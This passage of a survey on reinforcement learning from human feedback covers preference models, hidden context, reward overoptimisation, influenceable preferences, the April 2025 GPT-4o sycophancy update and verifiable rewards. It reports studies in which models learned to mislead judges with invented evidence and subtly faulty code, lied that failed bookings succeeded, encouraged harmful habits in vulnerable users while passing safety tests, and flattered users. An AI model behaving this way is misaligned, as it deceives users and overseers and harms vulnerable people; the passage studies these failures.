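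A flat link function makes this much worse. If one episode's reward is 12 higher than another's, raters under the Bradley–Terry model choose the worse one about once in 163,000 comparisons, so distinguishing a difference of 12 from one of 11 takes an enormous number of comparisons. The factor 1/α² is about 490 if reward differences can reach 3, and about 26 billion if they can reach 12. Wang and colleagues suspect that a better analysis could avoid this exponential growth.

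Two simpler approaches have other drawbacks. A learner could ask raters about every episode, but then their work grows with the length of the training run. It could instead learn the whole reward function first, as was done for InstructGPT, but without good data to start from, collecting the right episodes is at least as hard as the reinforcement learning problem.

### When comparisons can't determine the best reply

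Wang and colleagues also proved that if the link function is unknown, even unlimited comparisons may not determine the best policy.

Suppose reply A, the quick fix, leads to a good outcome for 61% of customers and a bad one for 39%, while reply B always leads to a middling outcome. Raters prefer good to middling 70% of the time, middling to bad 80% of the time, and good to bad 90.3% of the time. The logistic link and a second link both fit these figures. The second link gives a probability of 0.5 plus the difference in reward for differences up to 0.3, and rises about half as steeply after that.

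| Link function | Good | Middling | Bad | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | 0 |
| Second link | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 | 0 |

The help desk should send B if the first link is right and A if the second is. (The paper's proof swaps the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39, which makes B the better choice under both links. Switching them back repairs the argument.) The two links are so similar that they lead to different choices only when A's chance of a good outcome is between 60% and 62.1%, and in that range the wrong choice is only slightly worse.

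Comparisons reveal less when raters never make mistakes. If raters always prefer good to middling and middling to bad, the rewards could be 0.5, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −0.5. When A leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, its average reward is −0.25 in the first case, which is worse than a middling outcome, and 0.25 in the second, which is better. Any rewards in the right order fit the raters' answers, so the comparisons can't show whether A is better than a guaranteed middling outcome unless A's chance of a good outcome is 0 or 100%. Mistakes help the learner because their frequency is its only evidence of how much better one outcome is than another.

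If each reply always had the same outcome and there were no KL penalty, a ranking of the replies would be enough to identify the best policy. With the penalty, the best policy also depends on how much better one reply is than another, even when outcomes are fixed. For example, if the reference policy sends reply A 20% of the time and noise-free raters always prefer A, the best policy might send A 21% of the time or 99%. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which policy is best.

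### Majorities and strong minorities

So far all the raters have shared one reward. Suppose instead that reply A saves 60% of customers €2 of trouble compared with B, while B saves the other 40% €10 compared with A, because their tariff really is wrong. If customers compare the replies, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher learned reward, even though B is better by €2.80 per customer on average. If B saved the minority only €1, A would be better by €0.80 on average, but the comparison results would be the same.

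Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, which is anything that affects the raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Here it is whether the customer's tariff is wrong, but it can also be the rater's identity, instructions or passing mood. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who can't afford college without it.

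They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit still ranks replies by their Borda count when the answers depend on hidden context, provided that raters compare all pairs equally often. This ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent across replies and has the same distribution for each. The tariff example doesn't meet this condition because the same hidden fact raises the value of one reply and lowers that of the other.

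The fit can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Take three replies and three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

These groups produce the same win rates as the earlier example, in which A beats both other replies but B has the higher Borda count (65% to A's 60%). In every pair, the majority prefers the reply with the higher average, yet the reward model ranks B first.

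Changing the algorithm can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that every method that turns comparisons into a reward function fails to rank replies by average benefit for some preferences, even with unlimited data. Numerical scores would avoid the problem, because fitting them by least squares recovers the average, but people would have to score on a common scale. Shah and colleagues also found that people often make more mistakes when scoring than when comparing.

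Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. In the table, the first group wants A to win. If some of its members, making up a little over a tenth of all raters, claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below 60% and A would come first.

### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues address the problem by having the reward model give each reply a distribution of rewards. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other outputs a probability for each of several reward levels. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the reply or judge it by different standards.

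They tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no label for which standard applied. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one.

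| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over reward levels, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over reward levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores an answer by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution, so an answer that is helpful but harmful scores badly. The improvement comes from this caution, since scoring by the average of the same distribution did worse than the ordinary reward model. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

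Caution also isn't a general solution to disagreement, because it gives weight to whoever dislikes a reply most. That is desirable when a reply explains how to make weapons, but it could let a few people with extreme views veto a reply that everyone else finds useful.

### Separate rewards, combined rewards and games

If people want different things, the software could learn a separate reward for each person. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this by assuming that everyone's reward depends on the same few features of a reply, with weights that vary from person to person. The method learns the features from everyone's comparisons and each person's weights from that person's own comparisons. When individuals have made too few comparisons, a second version sorts people into groups and learns one reward per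 group.

Personalisation requires a record of who made each comparison, and it splits the data between people. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had divided its 33,000 ranking prompts equally, each would have ranked responses to about 825. Most chatbot users make no comparisons. Pooling people into larger groups gives each reward model more data but hides more of the differences within each group.

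A company that can deploy only one policy has to combine the individual rewards. Park and colleagues use rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. These rules need rewards on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. Adding up Bradley–Terry rewards would give a rater who picks A 99% of the time eleven times as much weight as one who picks B 60% of the time, although the first may just be more attentive.

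Park and colleagues also propose asking raters for a probability distribution over several answers, which needs no assumption linking choices to rewards. They add a cost for each rater, calculated so that answering honestly is in the rater's own interest. This works only if raters care about the outcome and the cost as the model assumes.

A third approach, often called Nash learning, does without rewards and looks for the von Neumann winner, the equilibrium of a game between two policies. Wang and colleagues show how to find this policy when raters judge only how an episode ends, for example by the final state of the customer's account. As in the method of Dudík and colleagues, two copies of an algorithm for adversarial rewards compete, but each controls a whole episode. This takes on the order of S² × A × H³/ε² episodes, where ε has a different meaning than before and measures how far the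 policy is from equilibrium. For the small help desk above, that is 540,000 episodes with one comparison each, which is ten times as many episodes as the interface needs but fewer comparisons. If judgements can depend on the whole episode, Wang and colleagues offer only a method that searches all plausible models of the environment and the raters, and they don't claim that it is computationally practical.

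The game handles preferences that form a cycle, but it doesn't protect a minority with strong preferences. Even when B would save the minority €10, A beats B 60% of the time, so the von Neumann winner always sends A.

The von Neumann winner can also differ from the best policy when a reward exists, if outcomes are random. In the example with two link functions, A's outcome beats B's with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 50.5%, so it sends A even if the logistic link is correct and B has the higher average reward.

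### What raters believe about the software

A rater who sees only part of an episode has to guess how it continues. Suppose a repair at the help desk takes three messages and the rater sees only the first. A rater who expects the software to complete the repair will prefer it to a quick fix. But if the software usually gets the later steps wrong, the quick fix would have been better for the customer.

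Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters should judge an action by what the software will be able to do after training, which may fall well short of perfect play. Their main theorem assumes a tabular learner, raters who answer without noise, and a policy that follows every answer. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy's return is at most δ/(1 − γ) below the return that ideal beliefs would have produced, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 can lower the return by up to 1.

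An experiment tested the idea with simulated raters on a 7 × 7 grid where the shortest route to the goal passed a cliff. The learner took a random action with some fixed probability, and the raters assumed either the right probability or a wrong one. When half of the actions were random, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, while raters who expected no random actions produced −8.5 because the learner walked too close to the cliff. Expecting too many random actions also lowered the return. When the learner never acted at random, raters who knew this produced a return of 7.9, while raters who expected 30% random actions produced 1.7. Raters who assumed the right probability did best at three of the four noise levels. At 10%, they produced 1.5, while raters who expected no random actions produced 3.1.

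Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs affect their choices by showing participants pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they analysed 46 participants per group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and the group without a video didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs can influence comparisons, but weaker evidence that they have a large effect in ordinary data collection.

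Dandekar and colleagues recommend that raters see representative examples of the software's current behaviour before comparing anything. Christiano and colleagues had instead told raters to consider only what happened in the clip, which avoids the guesswork if raters can follow the instruction.

### What raters can't check

Raters may also lack the information to judge what has already happened. Suppose the help desk's model can write "Your tariff is now correct" or "I have requested a correction and will confirm it next week". The first statement is false for one customer in five, but raters see only the text and prefer it 75% of the time. The reward model then scores the first reply ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate, because all raters lack the same information. The Bradley–Terry model treats mistakes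 as random noise around the true reward, but these mistakes all favour the same reply.

Training can make the problem worse by increasing the share of replies that look right and are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with tasks that had known answers. In the first task, a model with seven billion weights read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Wen and colleagues trained the models with PPO on three rewards:

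- for the questions, a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments
- also for the questions, a general reward model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers
- for the programs, a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study

They then had people judge the models' answers, from before and after training, to 250 questions and 250 programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. The judges didn't know which model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements.

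| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers judged correct | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers judged correct, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong answers were. With the specific reward, the readers' judgements became less accurate than random guessing.

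Wen and colleagues checked other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes when evaluating the trained model, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. The judges didn't try less hard either, since readers used the full three minutes for both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled the judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

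The trained model defended wrong answers with invented evidence that was more plausible, and it contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so judges relied on running a few tests. Some programs passed all of those tests but failed many others. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the judge's first test.

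A detector that examines a model's internal activity did little better than chance at recognising these programs. Anthropic had found that a similar method worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code. Methods that catch planted flaws may therefore miss those that arise from ordinary training.

The programming result calls for some caution because the reward came from a program that ran two easy tests, not directly from human judgement. Such a program is a cruder measure than most reward models, although its results correlated with people's judgements (0.59) almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The models were also small, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. But the general reward model came from a widely used source of human votes, and it affected wrong answers about as much as the specific one did.

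### How much error a learner can tolerate

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how regret depends on such errors. In each of K episodes, M sources, which may be people or reward models, compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's episode may differ from an ideal rater's, but for each source these differences add up to at most ω over all episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal rater's probability of preferring the learner to the reference policy, summed over all episodes.

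Their algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and problem complexity, and they prove that in general no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. With 10,000 episodes and four raters who are each off by one percentage point every time, the first term is 50 and ω is 100. Hiring 96 more raters with the same bias would reduce the first term to 10 but leave ω at 100.

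Pooling all the answers as if they were unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic algorithm that does this has regret of order ω√K or K, whichever is smaller. Here both equal 10,000, the most regret possible. The bias shifts the algorithm's estimates, but its confidence bounds allow only for random noise, so they may exclude the true values. Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where its estimates are still very uncertain, so a small bias distorts the estimates less.

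The bounds assume that one ideal rater exists, so they count all disagreement as error. Siththaranjan and colleagues' low-income students would count as imperfect sources if the ideal rater were well off. The limit ω must also hold whatever policy the learner uses. A bias that stays the same in every episode makes ω grow in proportion to K, and regret may then grow just as fast. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the judges made more errors as the policy changed, so a limit estimated from the original model's answers would have been too low for the trained model.

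## 2022 to 2026: what happens when a learned reward is maximised

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it would score some replies wrongly even if every rater were perfect. Training then searches for the replies with the highest scores. In a bandit or a game, the observed reward is correct on average, so a learner that overrates an action corrects its estimate by taking the action again. A fixed reward model gives an overrated reply the same score every time, so repeating the reply doesn't correct the error.

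### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose the help desk's language model writes 100 replies to a complaint and the software sends the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, with n = 100. Suppose also that the replies' true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution.

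1. The scores vary for two reasons, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores about 3.5.
3. The winner got this score partly by being good and partly by being overrated. Both vary equally, so each contributes half on average, and the winner's true reward is about 1.8.

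The errors average zero over all possible replies, but the reply the customer receives has an average error of about 1.8. With 10,000 replies to choose from, the chosen reply would score 5.4, of which 2.7 would be error.

The true reward still rises in this example, but more slowly than the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that this always happens when the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. The true reward can fall only if these conditions do not hold, for instance if the reward model is much less accurate for the kind of reply that training favours. Suppose the raters compared replies of up to 200 words, and the longer ones were usually better. The reward model learns to reward length, so training produces replies of 600 words, a length no rater has judged, and the score keeps rising even though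 customers stop reading the replies.

Gao and colleagues treat both effects as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call it overoptimisation when a higher score comes with a lower true reward, and they expect unfamiliar responses, not random noise, to cause most of it.

### The experiment with a synthetic judge

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, which has six billion weights, as a "gold" judge whose scores were correct by definition. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these comparisons, then maximised the proxy's score while recording the gold score. *Reward Model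 Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are likewise too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fit the gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d).

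The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. A larger α makes the gain rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. Choosing from 60,000 replies, 400 times as many, raises d to about 3.16 and lowers the gain to 0.66. The gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times for the reinforcement learning curve.

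Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it fails close to the starting point.

They varied several parts of the set-up:

- **Size of the reward model.** Larger proxies reached higher peaks. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights, and for reinforcement learning α could stay the same while β fell.
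- **Amount of data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but the constants followed no clean formula. Training four times on the same comparisons gained nothing, while four times as many comparisons gained a lot.
- **Size of the policy.** A policy with 6 billion weights started higher and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

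The last result differs from that of Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable game and traffic agents often exploited flawed rewards more. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the learned reward nor the gold reward, and those changes still count towards the divergence. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to a safe amount of optimisation with one method and too much with another.

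Most runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Fresh comparisons should help more. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model before each round, the formula adds β × d × ln k to the gain. The gain from a single round peaks at β × d, so splitting that distance into two rounds would raise it by 69%. This calculation assumes that every round is as effective as the first and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

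The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the synthetic judge, but not how far the judge departs from people's interests. If raters prefer a false claim that the tariff is now correct, a judge trained on their choices gives that claim a high score, and the experiment counts it as a success. The judge was also perfectly consistent, and because it had the same architecture as the proxies, it may share errors with them that human raters would not. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned against extending the curves to stronger policies.

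### What later work changed

The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, so its exact constants are of historical interest, but later studies found the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements were the gold standard, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

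In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed the missing formula for the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2 × p × M))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument for the second term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the others. The best it can do is find the highest of those 2M, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 × ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

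With σ = 1 and p = 1, the second term limits the gain to 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also implies that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they chose the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold reward reached as the number of responses increased. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the results rule out much faster growth but give little support for √(ln M) over ln M. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies.

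The theory explains why there is a ceiling but not why the true reward falls. In it, a response's score is exactly its average true reward given the comparisons, so maximising the score cannot lower the true reward on average. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and again used another reward model in place of people.

### When a KL penalty protects

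Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked which errors a KL penalty can control. They write the score as the true reward plus an error, and their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Heavy tails caused trouble for bandit learners because one huge reward could distort an average, but here the huge values are errors that the learner is searching for.

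Suppose a garbled reply has an average true reward but a score of t, while ordinary replies score 0. A policy that sends the garbled reply with probability 1/t raises the average score by 1 and gains nothing real. The divergence this requires depends on how often the reference policy already writes the reply:

| Score t | Share of garbled replies | KL if the reference probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it is e^(−t²/2) (light tail) |
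|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 500 |

Seeking extreme errors soon requires too much KL divergence if the errors have a light tail, but under a heavy tail the divergence needed to raise the average score falls as the errors grow, because the policy needs to produce them so rarely. Kwa and colleagues prove that under a heavy tail, for any average score, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward has a light tail, such a policy earns no more true reward than the reference policy. Training may not find these policies, since the theorem proves only that they exist.

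With light tails, making all fairly high-scoring replies somewhat more likely raises the average score with the least divergence. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 1 takes a divergence of only 0.5. If half the variance is independent error, as in the example of the 100 replies, half of that increase is in the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough raises the true reward above any given level.

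They also measured two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none that a policy could exploit for much gain. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases.

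If errors have light tails, Gao and colleagues should not have observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurred because the error depends on the true reward. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible replies perfectly but make large random errors on ordinary ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but almost all of the very highest scores would go to ordinary replies whose errors happened to raise their scores. Selecting harder for high scores would then stop improving the replies.

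Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure but, like DQN's reward clipping, can hide real differences between large and small rewards. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Customers whose preferences change

Everything so far assumes that people's preferences stay the same while the software learns to satisfy them. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a long exchange with a chatbot may influence users well after it ends, so responses cannot be judged in isolation.

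*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to this case. Its model adds a variable for the person's state of mind, which affects how they rate each action. The software's actions can change that state of mind. The paper is theoretical, and its main example is a recommender system that can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist.

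The same structure fits the help desk. Suppose the software can add a line to its replies saying that billing errors are normal and not worth checking. An ordinary customer rates the line −1 but is persuaded by it, and rates it +1 the next time. A reply without the line earns 0, and the customer then goes back to caring about errors. Adding the line every time earns a total of −1 over one contact, 0 over two and 1 over three, so a learner that maximises total reward over three or more contacts will add it for every customer.

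Putting the customer's state of mind into the state lets the learner predict the ratings, but it doesn't settle whose rating should count. With three contacts, different choices give different policies:

| Whose rating counts | Ordinary customer at the start | Persuaded customer at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The customer at each contact | Always add the line | Always add the line |
| The customer after the last contact | Always add the line | Always add the line |
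| The customer before the first contact | Never add it | Always add the line |
| Both versions, neither of which may be worse off than without the line | Never add it | Never add it |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each can either encourage influence that people would object to or make the software too cautious. The objective in the last row looks safest here, but it would also stop the help desk from teaching customers to check their tariffs if some version of the customer disliked the lesson. We can't tell from the numbers which kind of influence this is, because a line that corrects a false belief would produce the same table.

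Shortening the horizon removes influence that raises reward only after several contacts, but it also hides delayed harm. Falsely promising a refund within the hour pleases the customer today, and only a learner that counts later contacts can detect the loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the second row of the table, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

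In a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a recommender trained without a penalty for changing preferences scored 7.49 by its simulated users' current preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. A recommender trained with the penalty scored 5.28 by current preferences and 6.21 by initial ones.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, training made responses with good ratings more likely, and the next round used the updated model.

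The conversations covered four situations, and the simulated feedback could reward bad behaviour in each:

- Users in therapy-like chats wanted support for harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see this, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to play down the risks.
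- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion weights, learned them too.

In a further test of the therapy-like chats, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This is how a contextual bandit algorithm should behave with such a reward, since it can treat 2% of users differently without losing reward from the rest. This targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before training.

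Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some situations. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, which is harder to notice.

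The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues say their set-up for advice on harmful actions is unrealistic, and that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about who will judge its response. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

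### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

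For example, suppose the help desk's main reward favours reply B by 0.2, customers' ratings favour reply A by 0.1, and ratings make up 40% of the total reward. B then leads by 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08. If one change raises the ratings' share to 60%, B still leads by 0.02. If a second change raises it to 80%, A leads by 0.04. Each change adds 20 percentage points, so either one alone would have been harmless.

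OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their ratings were not an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the update on the same kind of signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

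This is a single case, described by the company responsible. OpenAI made several changes at once and published no comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The case does fit the pattern in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where the usual tests also failed to detect the problem.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and described them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

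## 2024 to 2026: automatic checks as rewards, and agents that act over many steps

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but on some tasks a program called a verifier can check whether the answer is right. It might compare the result of a calculation with a known answer or run code against tests. Researchers call training on these results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

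Suppose the help desk's model has to work out what a customer who was charged the wrong tariff should have paid. The company knows the right amount for thousands of old complaints, so a program can give a reward of 1 when the model's figure matches and 0 when it doesn't.

### What a check restores and what it leaves out

This reward doesn't depend on what raters know or like. Raters who couldn't see the customer's account preferred a false claim that the tariff was now correct, but a program that reads the account gives that claim a reward of 0 every time. As in an Atari game, nobody has to estimate the reward from people's choices.

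A verifier checks only what its author thought to test. A reply with the right amount earns a reward of 1 even if it is rude or if two errors in the calculation cancelled out.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into such gaps when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training started from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and used no demonstrations or comparisons. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and gave equal weight to a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for schools, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the reward did not discourage either. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the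 company added a reward for the share of words in the right language, although this slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek still needed reward models for requests that no program can check, such as writing tasks. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers rated by another language model. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only 400 of the 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the language model to exploit the reward model. It avoided learned rewards on reasoning tasks for the same reason.

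| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6% | 92.3% |

The mathematics score hardly changed between the two models. The large gains on the other tests came after DeepSeek added demonstrations and reward models.

A check of the final answer also doesn't test how the model reached it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the written reasoning affects the model's answer by cutting the reasoning short at different points and recording how much the answer changes. It also gives the reasoning to another model to test whether it points clearly to one answer. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure either property, and it adds both measures to the reward. A help desk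 rewarded only for correct amounts could send the right refund with an explanation that had nothing to do with the calculation.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the method does the following:

1. It draws a group of answers from the current policy.
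2. It gives each answer a reward, here 1 or 0 from the verifier.
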